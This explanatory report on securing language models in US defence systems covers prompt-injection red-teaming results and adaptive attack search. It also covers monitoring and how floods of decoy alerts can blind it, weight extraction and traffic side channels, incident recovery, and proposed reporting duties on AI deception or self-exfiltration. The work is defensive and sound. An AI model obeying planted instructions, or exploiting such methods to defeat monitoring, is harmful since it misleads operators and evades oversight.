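In red teaming, the logistics team's assistant obeyed planted instructions in 9 of 200 documents. The scans in the same approval file could not detect this weakness, because a scanner compares the software on a server with a public list of known flaws, and a model's tendency to obey planted text is not on that list. Each listed flaw has a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, and a scanner can use the list to detect, for example, that a library is two versions out of date.

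DoD tells teams to scan for known flaws and insecure code whenever they add a model to a system, but it says scanning is only one part of managing the risk.

A red team first agrees with the owner on what counts as a harmful result, such as an answer that leaves out the cracked pier, and on what the team may know and access. For example, the team may be limited to planting documents to simulate a distant enemy, or given a copy of the weights to simulate one who has captured a truck. The team records every attempt, including failures, so that it can calculate a success rate. After the owner makes changes, the team tests the system again, preferably with new attacks.

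Scoring a test attack can be harder than carrying it out. Software can check whether an agent called a forbidden tool, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a summary left out something important. Testers can, for example, run each question with and without the planted text and give a logistics officer both answers, unlabelled, to compare.

### Public exercises

DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office ran a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot with the non-profit Humane Intelligence and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. That count doesn't give a failure rate without the number of attempts, and the participants were medical staff rather than trained attackers. The models are also out of date. The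 choice of testers is still worth copying, because a doctor will notice a plausible but wrong diagnosis that a security specialist would miss.

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a more hostile test the same month. The institute used AgentDojo to measure how often planted text could hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. An owner who ran only the first test would have badly underestimated the risk.

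The institute also repeated its attacks, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The average success rate across five attack goals rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. An enemy who plants a document can get repeated tries with no further effort, because the attack runs again each time an analyst's question retrieves the document.

Newer models resist far better, but as Google DeepMind's swarm tests showed, repeated tries still wear them down.

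DARPA, DoD's research agency, started the SABER programme in 2025 to build a standing red team for AI in battlefield equipment. It concentrates on autonomous ground and air vehicles, so much of the work is about deceiving sensors rather than about language models. Its methods include electronic warfare, physical attacks and tampered data, which makes it closer to the brigade's situation than any office test. DARPA seems to have published no results, and it may well classify them.

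Congress may make adversarial testing a routine part of deployment. A May 2026 text of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have DoD create a framework for putting AI systems on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would include adversarial testing and a registry of each system's versions and security status, but the text does not set a passing standard for the tests.

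### What a clean test proves

Suppose a red team tries 300 attacks and none succeeds. If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no success is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A clean result would therefore be unlikely if the true rate were above 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tries. The last column of the table shows what the limit would mean if an enemy planted 500 independent documents.

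| Tries without a success | Rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance at that rate that at least one of 500 documents works |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 99.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

If a model fails in 9 of 200 tries, its true failure rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. If a new version then fails in 6 of 200, the authorising official has little reason to believe it is safer.

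Testers often overestimate how many independent tries they have made. If 300 attacks are 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of an idea tend to fail together, the limit is about 9.5% rather than 1%.

An attacker who adapts causes a deeper problem, because the calculation covers only attacks drawn the way the testers drew theirs. Suppose one wording in 10,000 works against the model every time. A red team that tries 300 random wordings has a 97% chance of finding nothing. An enemy with a copy of the model can try 20,000 in private, with an 86% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then put it in every document. The success rate in the field is then close to 100%, even though the red team's 1% limit was correct for a random wording.

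The red team has to search for attacks as the enemy would, by learning from each failure and practising on a copy of the model. Running more random tests is not a substitute. Even then, a clean result shows only that this team found no attack with the time and computing power it had. The file should therefore record the team's effort as well as the result. An authorising official learns more from "no success after two weeks by four people with access to the model's weights" than from "0 of 300 attacks succeeded".

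### What to record

Monitoring is meant to catch attacks that testing missed. Security staff will also need the logs to work out afterwards what happened, so the application should record more than the question and the answer.

| Record | What it can settle later |
|---|---|
| User, session label and time | Whose account asked, and who may read the entry |
| Hashes of the weights and standing instructions | Whether somebody changed the model or its orders |
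| Identity and hash of each passage fetched | Which answers a planted document could have affected |
| Exact inputs and results of each tool call | What an agent did, as opposed to what it reported |
| Settings for randomness | Whether investigators can reproduce the answer |
| Decisions by filters and human approvers | Which safeguard failed |

Some patterns in these records deserve a closer look. A single passage may turn up in answers to unrelated questions, which suggests that someone wrote it so that the system would retrieve it. An agent may call a tool unrelated to the user's request. One account may send dozens of slightly different versions of a question, as an insider would when looking for a wording that works. All of these can have innocent causes. For example, a new clerk may rephrase a question many times out of confusion.

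The headquarters can also ask the model the same 50 questions every morning and compare the answers with approved ones. This check would reveal swapped weights or altered instructions if the answers suddenly changed, but it would not detect a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the 50 questions.

DoD requires a monitoring strategy suited to the mission. An authorising official may accept the risk of not monitoring a system, but must document and justify this in the plan of action and in an exception to policy. The Chief Digital and AI Office and each system's owner have yet to set most of the standards for how often to check performance and how far it may drop before somebody acts.

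### Attacks on the monitoring itself

DoD also warns about "chaff data", named after the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar. An enemy floods a system with material, true or false, to influence its output. For example, hundreds of accurate but trivial reports about potholes on a northern route could crowd the engineers' survey out of the few passages that the application fetches.

The second warning is about queries and data that make monitoring more time-consuming. Suppose the 400 staff at the logistics headquarters get 20,000 answers a day, and the monitoring software flags 0.5% of them. Checking those 100 alerts at six minutes each takes ten hours, which two people can manage. If an enemy seeds a few popular documents with harmless text that looks like an attack, the share might rise to 2%, and checking the alerts would take 40 hours a day. The security staff would probably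 make the software less sensitive, and it could then miss a real attack.

Sorting the alerts by cause makes them much faster to review. If the 300 extra alerts all come from five documents, one person can review those documents in half an hour. The staff should also check some answers at random, because an enemy can't influence which ones they pick. If they check 1% of answers and a planted passage distorts ten a day, they have about a 10% chance of picking a distorted answer on any given day and a 50% chance over a week, though the checker may not notice the distortion.

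### When the maker cannot see the logs

A commercial AI company watches for attacks across all its customers, and the people who read the alerts can ask the people who trained the model to fix it. On a classified network, these two groups work for different organizations. DoD has the logs but often can't change a proprietary model, and the company that can change it, such as Anthropic, may not see them.

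The simplest remedy is to let a few of the company's staff with the right clearances read the logs on site. But they can't take the evidence back to their laboratory, and most of their colleagues won't have clearances.

DoD could also give the company a harmless imitation of the attack. A cleared analyst rewrites the planted text around an invented subject, such as deliveries to a supermarket, and checks that the new version still fools the model. An official authorized to release it then reviews it and sends it to the company. The review takes time, and the imitation may lose the detail that made the attack work. The original planted text can be sensitive even though the enemy wrote it, because releasing it would reveal which enemy documents DoD had obtained.

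The House Armed Services Committee text calls for a way to share relevant logs, system data and "model information" in time for analysis and response. It does not specify how a company would receive information from a classified log.

### Recovery, step by step

Suppose an officer at the logistics headquarters notices on a Thursday that the assistant no longer mentions the cracked pier. The security staff find a hostile instruction in a road report that entered the retrieval store twelve days earlier. They don't yet know whether an intruder also has access to the server. A reasonable order of work is:

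1. **Isolate.** They disconnect the server, stop new documents from entering the store and cancel any agent actions still waiting. The server stays switched on, because its memory may hold evidence. The staff go back to the printed list of bridges.
2. **Preserve evidence.** They copy the memory, disks, logs, retrieval store and any notes an agent kept, and take a hash of each copy. Deleting the road report first would feel like progress, but it would destroy the best evidence of how the attack worked.
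3. **Revoke credentials.** Working from a different machine, they cancel the passwords, tokens and keys that the server and its administrators used. If they issued new ones on the affected server, an intruder might simply read them.
4. **Restore.** They rebuild the server from approved software and load the weights from an offline copy after checking the signature. They restore the document store as it was before the road report arrived, then add the later documents back in batches after checking them.
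5. **Test again.** They repeat the attack, along with new variations of it, before anyone uses the assistant.

The fifth step is easy to skip when convoys are waiting. But restoring verified weights only removes an intruder's changes, and the model still has the weakness that made it follow the instructions in the road report. The team may have to restrict which documents the assistant can read until a better model is available.

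Isolation also has drawbacks, because the intruder learns that somebody has noticed and the defenders can no longer watch what the intruder does next. For a system that routes convoys, stopping the harm is usually more important than gathering that intelligence.

### Finding the tainted answers

The staff also have to find out which earlier answers the attack affected. The assistant gave 240,000 answers over twelve days, but the search is manageable if the logs list the passages used for each one. Suppose the application fetched the road report for 310 of them. Investigators can rerun those questions on the preserved system with and without the report. They should run each version several times, since answers vary between runs. If 40 answers change in a way that matters, they warn those users first.

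The contamination can spread beyond the 40 answers. An analyst may have pasted one of them into a report, and that report may now be in the retrieval store. An answer is suspect if its inputs included the planted document or any text copied from another suspect answer. Investigators have to keep applying this rule until they find no more suspect answers. They will still miss any order that an officer gave by radio from memory of a suspect answer.

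If an intruder replaced the weights, every answer since the last trustworthy check is suspect. A server that gives 20,000 answers a day and loads its weights only once could leave 240,000 to review after twelve days. Reloading and checking the weights every night would cut that to 20,000, provided the intruder could not tamper with the check. Even that is more than anyone will re-examine in practice, so the headquarters would start with decisions it can still reverse, such as those about tomorrow's convoys.

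### Proposed duties to report

A supplier's commercial customers may be attacked before DoD is. If the supplier finds a wording that reliably hijacks its model, every DoD office that uses the model needs to know. DoD contractors must already report a cyber attack on systems that hold DoD's controlled unclassified information within 72 hours, but that rule was not written for flaws in how a model behaves. Several bills would go further.

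The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, is the most detailed. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 2 June 2026. Companies that supply "frontier" models, which the Secretary of Defense would designate, would have to report four kinds of incident within 72 hours of discovery:

- theft of weights or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by a model to copy itself out;
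- attempts by a foreign adversary to reach sensitive AI information or systems;
- a compromise of the supply chain;
- tampering with items such as training data, retrieval stores, standing instructions or safety filters.

They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or backdoor, or previously undisclosed dangerous behaviour such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. DoD would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees of Congress. The bill also covers incidents that DoD discovers itself.

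In October, Gillibrand and Republican senator Jim Banks put forward a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would require companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell DoD about their security practices and who has access to their model weights, and to certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate.

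| | Banks and Gillibrand bill | S. 4656 | House defence bill, May text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Contractors with AI deals of $100 million or more | Suppliers of designated "frontier" models | Not specified; DoD would set up a department-wide programme |
| Incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Prompt" |
| Serious flaws | Seven days after finding that the issue is material | Seven days after discovery | "Prompt" |
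| Notice to Congress | Not reported | Within seven days | Yearly report, 2027 to 2031 |

The House provision mainly covers DoD's own systems. One official would collect reports of incidents and vulnerabilities from across DoD and decide whether each needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response. After a department-wide incident, DoD would have to confirm that the fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. Near misses would count as incidents, and the provision would protect soldiers, civilians and contractors from retaliation if they report in good faith.

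### How the bills relate and where they stand

The two Gillibrand bills have the same deadlines. The later one, from October, appears to keep the reporting part of S. 4656 but drop the limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which may make it easier to pass. S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee in June, and the later bill was still a proposal when Vincent described it.

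The annual defence bill is a more likely route, because Congress passes one every year. Basumallik and colleagues noted in July that both chambers' drafts dealt with reporting inside DoD. The Senate Armed Services Committee said in its summary that its version included a central repository for incidents involving autonomous weapons and AI. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), left the committee on 15 June. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its version by mid-October.

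It is less clear whether the defence bill will require suppliers to report potential insider threats. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described bipartisan language in the bill that would require this of AI contractors. But Representative Ronny Jackson's proposal on the same subject, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offers contractors only guidance and states that they need not follow it.

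The House committee released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December. Negotiators often rewrite or drop sections at this stage, so the duties in the May text may not have survived. The final text was not yet law. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House and Senate were taking different approaches because the Senate wanted to combine the defence bill with other legislation, including temporary government funding.

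### Arguments for and against

Banks argues that adversaries are trying to steal American AI and that reports would give DoD "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". Gillibrand told Vincent that DoD is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". DoD is also a large enough customer to impose such terms by contract before Congress agrees on rules for the whole industry. The strongest practical argument is that if a supplier waits a month to disclose a flaw, DoD's offices can't begin to test or fix anything during that month, however fast their own procedures are.

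One objection to early reports is that they contain little, because three days after a break-in a company may not know what the thief took. S. 4656 allows for this by calling only for what the company knows at the time, with updates later. Another is that a collection of reports about unfixed flaws would be valuable to a spy, and S. 4656 would send each report to at least six offices besides the one that first receives it.

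Companies might also look less hard for dangerous behaviour if finding it starts a reporting deadline. This risk is greater under the Banks and Gillibrand bill, because its seven days begin when a company finds that an issue is material, and the company could delay that decision. S. 4656 also counts what a reasonable person would consider material. The House approach, which protects people who report, may produce more honest accounts, though its term "prompt" is too vague to enforce.

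Too many reports could be as bad as too few. Basumallik and colleagues caution Congress to consider how much staff time reporting takes. S. 4656 sets no minimum severity for reportable tampering with a retrieval store. An intelligence office that collects enemy documents might find planted instructions every week, and the bill, read literally, would require DoD to notify Congress of each one. A threshold, such as evidence that the planted text changed an answer or an action, would limit reports to the incidents that matter.

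Suppliers' duties also all depend on a contract. If DoD downloads an open model from a developer it has no contract with, that developer has no duty to report a flaw, and DoD may learn of it from the news.

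## Comparison with commercial cloud security

Most organisations that use a language model rent it from a company and reach it over the internet. DoD also rents models, and its rules for cloud services build on a civilian scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A model on a secret network therefore shares many of its protections, and some of its weaknesses, with an ordinary commercial one.

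### FedRAMP and its reforms

FedRAMP began in 2011 so that agencies could share one security assessment of a cloud service. An accredited outside company checks the service against the same catalogue of controls that DoD uses. Each agency must still decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people thought a "FedRAMP authorization" meant the whole government had accepted the risk. FedRAMP now calls its approval a certification. It has also replaced its Low, Moderate and High grades with Classes A to D.

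Under 20x, a new route to certification, providers submit evidence that is easier to measure and reuse. The route began as a pilot in 2025 and became widely available in June 2026, as FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced, although Class D was still at the pilot stage. The older route, Rev5, closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. DISA's 2025 guide refers to the old Moderate and High grades, so DoD needs a way to match the new classes to its impact levels.

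FedRAMP has dropped plans of action and milestones because providers mostly used them to tolerate weaknesses for long periods. Providers now keep a list of accepted weaknesses. Such a list would suit the logistics assistant, whose plan of action had an entry with no closing date. But DoD still uses plans of action, and the authorising official can at least use one to require a repeat of the attack test.

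The new rules also shorten the deadline for reporting some security incidents to as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The bills before Congress would give DoD's AI suppliers 72 hours to report. A short deadline works for a break-in that sets off an alarm, but it helps much less when a model has been leaving warnings out of summaries unnoticed for twelve days.

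### What DoD adds at each level

DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) uses the name "FedRAMP+" for the controls that DoD adds to FedRAMP's, along with stricter settings for some that FedRAMP already has. The additions grow with the impact level:

- **IL2:** DoD accepts services on FedRAMP's public marketplace, as the *Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook* (2024) explains.
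- **IL4:** The provider needs FedRAMP Moderate or High, plus FedRAMP+ controls.
- **IL5:** The provider needs FedRAMP High, plus a stricter set of FedRAMP+ controls.
- **IL6:** The provider needs all this, the controls for national security systems, and cleared buildings and staff.

The IL4 and IL5 figures come from *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a guide by Knox Systems, which sells pre-approved hosting. The IL6 control list has changed the most. DISA's 2024 revision added 209 controls and removed 47, according to the compliance consultancy InfusionPoints (2024).

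DISA gives each approved service at IL4 or above a provisional authorisation, which the customer's authorising official then uses as a basis for their own decision. A chatbot that runs on another company's cloud inherits that cloud's weaknesses as well as its protections. If the cloud loses its authorisation, the chatbot may lose its own.

DISA also looks at requirements that the numbered controls don't cover. An IL4 or IL5 service must keep working if DoD cuts itself off from the internet during a conflict, and its private link to DoD must not become a back door into NIPRNet. A language model could fail the first requirement in ways that are easy to overlook, such as relying on a web search or sending each prompt to a safety filter in a different data centre.

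DISA's newest version of the guide, V1R7, dates from 30 June 2026 and mainly affects staff. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) explains that DISA now counts everyone at the provider with access to the systems as an administrator. At IL4, IL5 and IL6, they all need a Tier 3 investigation, the background check that also supports a secret clearance. IL6 also requires US citizenship, eligibility for classified access and a need to know. A provider may escort a cleaner through the building, but an escort doesn't exempt someone who logs in from these rules.

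The stricter checks close a gap, because a support engineer with no special title may still be able to read customers' data. They also reduce the number of people who can help. An AI company's best expert on a fault can't log in to fix it without an investigation on file. InfusionPoints, which sells help with these rules, wants DoD to phase them in, because the government decides how fast investigations go.

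A newcomer to IL6 faces a circular problem because it can't get its authorisation without a facility clearance, or the clearance without a classified contract. Companies that already have classified work avoid this delay, which makes it harder for DoD to widen its choice of suppliers.

### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers and their customers divide the security work according to how much the customer rents. The table shows how this division applies to a language model.

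| Task | Ready-made chatbot | Provider's model in DoD's own application | DoD's copy of a model on rented servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the building and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Patch the software that runs the model | Provider | Provider | DoD |
| Choose and check the weights | Provider | Provider | DoD |
| Write standing instructions and fetch documents | Mostly provider | DoD | DoD |
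| Decide who may log on and what they may enter | DoD | DoD | DoD |

DoD must write some of the provider's duties into the contract. In the 2024 version of the guide, InfusionPoints counted nine controls of this kind at IL4 and 13 at IL5 and IL6.

Responsibility for planted instructions is hard to divide this way, because the provider trains the model to resist them and DoD chooses the documents that the model reads. If the model obeys a sentence in a captured file, the provider can say that DoD let the file in, and DoD can say that the model should have ignored it. A contract that sets a maximum success rate on an agreed attack test would settle more of these disputes than a list of controls, though a determined attacker may still succeed more often than the test attacks do.

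DoD has more defences to choose from when it runs its own copy of a model. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, a customer can use 20 without the provider's help. The other 30 require control of the model or the software that runs it. These include training a model to ignore planted text and keeping each user's cache separate. A headquarters with an open model on its own servers could in principle use any of them, but it would need staff who know how. If DoD's contract for a proprietary model forbids altering it, DoD can change the software around the model but can't retrain it.

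With its own copy on its own server, DoD can also check what it is running by comparing the file's hash with that of the signed original. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of nine companies that rented out Llama models. On 11 of 31 services, the output differed measurably from that of the weights Meta had published. A provider might, for example, have compressed the model to save money. Customers can test for this by comparing many answers with those of the original weights, but not if the maker keeps the weights secret. No standard in the review requires providers to let customers verify which model answered.

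### Air-gapped products

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services that work without the public internet. Amazon and Microsoft run secret and top secret regions for the US government, which are separate copies of their clouds run by staff with security clearances. In May 2024 Microsoft said that GPT-4 was running in an isolated cloud it had built for US intelligence agencies. Google sells Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a set of servers and software that a customer can install in its own building. The customer can run it or pay Google or another contractor to run it.

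Allies buy these products too. In July 2024 Australia's government announced that Amazon would build it a top secret cloud for at least A$2 billion over ten years. In November 2025 NATO's Communications and Information Agency signed a contract with Google for the air-gapped product, to serve a NATO analysis and training centre in Poland.

Much of the appeal of an isolated network to a US ally is control over its own data and servers. The American company that supplies the model has no connection through which to read the data or switch off the servers. It could still stop sending updates, for instance if the US government told it to, and the model would then gradually become more vulnerable to new attacks. An ally that wants to guard against this needs a second supplier or an open model that its own staff can maintain.

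### Three deployments side by side

The table describes typical arrangements. Contracts differ, and DoD has published few of the terms for classified systems.

| | Ordinary commercial service | Government cloud at IL5 | Classified deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | The company's own checks | Tier 3 investigation; limits on nationality | The same investigation, plus US citizenship, clearance and need to know |
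| Physical separation | Hardware shared with other customers | Usually separate from non-government customers | Dedicated machines in cleared buildings |
| Network access | Public internet | Through a DoD access point | Only from the classified network |
| Encryption keys | Usually the provider's; the customer's own as an option | DoD's for stored data | DoD's |
| Who sees prompts | The provider's software, and some staff in abuse reviews | DoD, and vetted provider staff where their work requires it | DoD and cleared operators; usually not the model's maker |
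| Speed of updates | Hours or days | Slower, because DoD tests first | Slower still, because updates also have to cross the gap |
| Abuse monitoring | The provider, across all its customers | DoD, with some help from the provider | DoD alone, in most cases |
| Outside testing | Researchers, customers and hobbyists worldwide | Accredited assessors, DISA and NSA | Cleared government teams and contractors |
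| Liability | Capped by contract, often at about a year's fees | Set by contract; DoD accepts the remaining risk | As for IL5, with terms mostly unpublished |

Liability probably matters least of these to a headquarters. A refund of a year's fees would not make up for losing a convoy that followed a false route, and a company that had to insure against such losses might refuse to sell to DoD. Liability may still influence a supplier beforehand, because a company that owes nothing when its model fails has less reason to pay for testing on military documents.

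### The case for classified hosting

Many published attacks on language models need a connection that an outsider to a classified network does not have. Researchers recovered one layer of the weights of OpenAI's commercial models for less than $20 by sending ordinary queries and reading the returned probabilities. Others watched encrypted traffic between users and commercial assistants. The assistants sent each token in its own packet, so the packet's size revealed the token's length. A trained model used only these lengths to reconstruct 29% of the responses and infer the topic of 55%.

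Zhou and colleagues report that both attacks worked on live commercial services. An outsider cannot send the queries or watch the packets on an air-gapped network. An insider might be able to do both, but must first pass vetting and risks arrest.

Classified hosting also limits the damage from carelessness. If an analyst pastes a secret report into a chatbot on SIPRNet, the report stays on a network that DoD has approved for it, although it may still reach a colleague without a need to know. Pasting it into a public chatbot would put a copy outside the government's control.

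IL5 gives part of this protection. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports that OpenAI says data in ChatGPT Mil stays inside the government's environment and that it won't train its public models on that data. This is a promise about what the company will do, whereas an air gap makes it physically difficult to transfer the data. DoD can write the promise into a contract and audit compliance, which may well be enough for travel forms and supply paperwork.

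### The case for commercial services

A commercial provider meets new attacks sooner because it handles far more text. Suppose one request in a million contains a new kind of planted instruction. A service with 100 million requests a day will meet it about 100 times a day. The logistics headquarters, which answers 20,000 requests a day, will meet it about once in 50 days. If its security staff noticed the attack, they would have only one example to learn from.

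The provider can also fix a vulnerability for all its customers at once. After researchers recovered part of a model's weights from the probabilities it returned, providers restricted the features that had made this possible. A unit that cannot receive such a fix stays exposed for much longer.

Public services also attract testers whom DoD would struggle to hire. Anthropic had outsiders attack a prototype protected by Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on every forbidden question. Anthropic then found that a newer version raised the share of refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For the logistics headquarters, the same rise would mean about 76 more refusals a day. DoD can't assume its own figure would be similar, because military questions resemble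 harmful content more than most people's questions do.

These advantages are weaker against an enemy who targets DoD specifically. A planted sentence that works only on questions about bridges in the north will never appear in a commercial provider's logs. A provider that monitors its users closely may notice an enemy practising attacks on the public version of its model, but it can't see an enemy practising with an open model on its own computers.

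DoD can get some of the benefit of public testing while staying isolated. If public testing leads a company to train a model that better resists attacks, that resistance is in the weights and arrives on the classified network with the next version. The provider's monitoring and its filter updates, which it issues within hours, don't transfer. For secret work, hosting a model in isolation after thousands of outsiders have attacked it seems better than using an unknown model behind an air gap or a well-tested one on the internet. DoD then has to shorten the delay between a public fix and its arrival on the secret network.

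### Protections that carry over unchanged

Defences against manipulation mostly act on text, so it makes little difference to them where the server is. These work in the same way on a commercial service and on a secret network:

- markers around untrusted documents, and filters that read them first;
- designs such as CaMeL, which keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do;
- answering from each retrieved passage separately and comparing the results;
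- checks on an agent's tool calls in ordinary software;
- resistance that the developer has trained into the weights.

All but the last can run on top of a commercial model that the customer can't alter. An office could therefore use an unclassified cloud and invented documents to build its application and test it against attacks, then move the finished design to SIPRNet. It should repeat the tests on SIPRNet with real documents, which may set off more false alarms.

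Classified hosting reduces the amount of malicious text that reaches a model, but DoD's additional controls on buildings, staff and keys do not change how the model responds to that text. Given the same weights, text and surrounding software, a model is as easy to fool at IL6 as on the open internet.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, DoD's general-purpose platform, is a working example of the table's middle column. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had a million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes DoD official James Mazol as saying in September that 1.7 million of DoD's 3 million personnel had used it, about 500,000 of them almost daily. Only about 80,000 had been using generative AI when the current administration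 took office.

A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than Mazol's total of 1.7 million for the whole period. Mazol's total was probably out of date, since it had already been in circulation for weeks.

The military version of ChatGPT took much longer to arrive than Gemini's users might have expected. Work on it began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official still hoped for early July, but it opened on 31 August. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), a former defence official who had taken part in such tests describes the process. DISA builds the environment, including finding enough computing power and tracking users and their permissions, and NSA looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

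The seven months therefore included a lot of building as well as testing, and DoD has not said how much time each took. The total is still far longer than the 30 days that DoD's AI strategy allows for new models. A later version of ChatGPT should take less time because the environment now exists. If each version took seven months, DoD's staff would always be using a model that attackers had been studying for more than half a year.

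A higher classification doesn't always mean a longer wait for a model. Maven moved off Claude months before September, so some of its users seem to have had ChatGPT before the office staff on GenAI.mil did. DoD had an urgent reason to replace Claude in Maven, which suggests that priority can matter as much as the network's classification.

GenAI.mil is also less capable than AI services sold to the public. In September an official told Vincent that it had no API, the interface that lets other programs use a model, and that the official could not build agents or use the platform inside an email inbox. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription.

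Other accounts disagree about agents. Harper cites a senior official's earlier statement that staff had already made 100,000 of them on the platform, and in July DoD was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. The accounts may be using the word differently, since some people call a saved set of instructions for filling out travel forms an agent, while others mean a program that can read an inbox and send replies. Access may also differ between offices.

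If the official is right, the missing features at least limit what a planted sentence can do. But the restriction also slows work, and an employee who finds the approved tool twelve times slower may be tempted to take work home and use an unapproved one, which DoD has not vetted and where it has no logs or control over the data.

Critics think adoption has already outpaced discipline. In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, Cody (2026) argues that the main danger is people's habits, citing research in which users often told conversational systems more than they told human interviewers or questionnaires. Military enthusiasts have also repeatedly posted restricted documents on the forum of the video game *War Thunder* to win arguments about weapons. Cody thinks training and accreditation can reduce such lapses, but that neither makes it possible to predict what millions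 of users will do once the tool feels ordinary.

Cody reports no breach of GenAI.mil, and people who leak documents to win arguments on a game forum are not representative of DoD's staff. The number of users is a stronger reason to expect spills. If one in 10,000 of the 500,000 heavy users pastes something too sensitive into the platform on a given day, DoD has 50 spills to trace through chats, files and logs that day. Some managers are also pushing their staff to use the platform more. One official told Vincent about refusing to look at any work product that had not been through AI at least once.

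Cameron Stanley, DoD's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference where Mazol spoke that putting AI into everything "scares me", mainly because there isn't enough computing power. He wants to use smaller models where they are good enough, which would save money. But smaller models may be worse at resisting planted instructions, so DoD should test for this before it switches.

Mazol said DoD will put the most advanced models on SIPRNet, on JWICS and in special access programmes, which restrict information even more tightly. People will bring their habits from GenAI.mil with them. A planner who has spent a year pasting whole folders into a chatbot will probably do the same on SIPRNet. The files would not reach the internet, but a colleague's next question might retrieve them. DoD could gauge how serious the problem is by counting spills per thousand users on GenAI.mil each month before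 it opens the same tools on classified networks.
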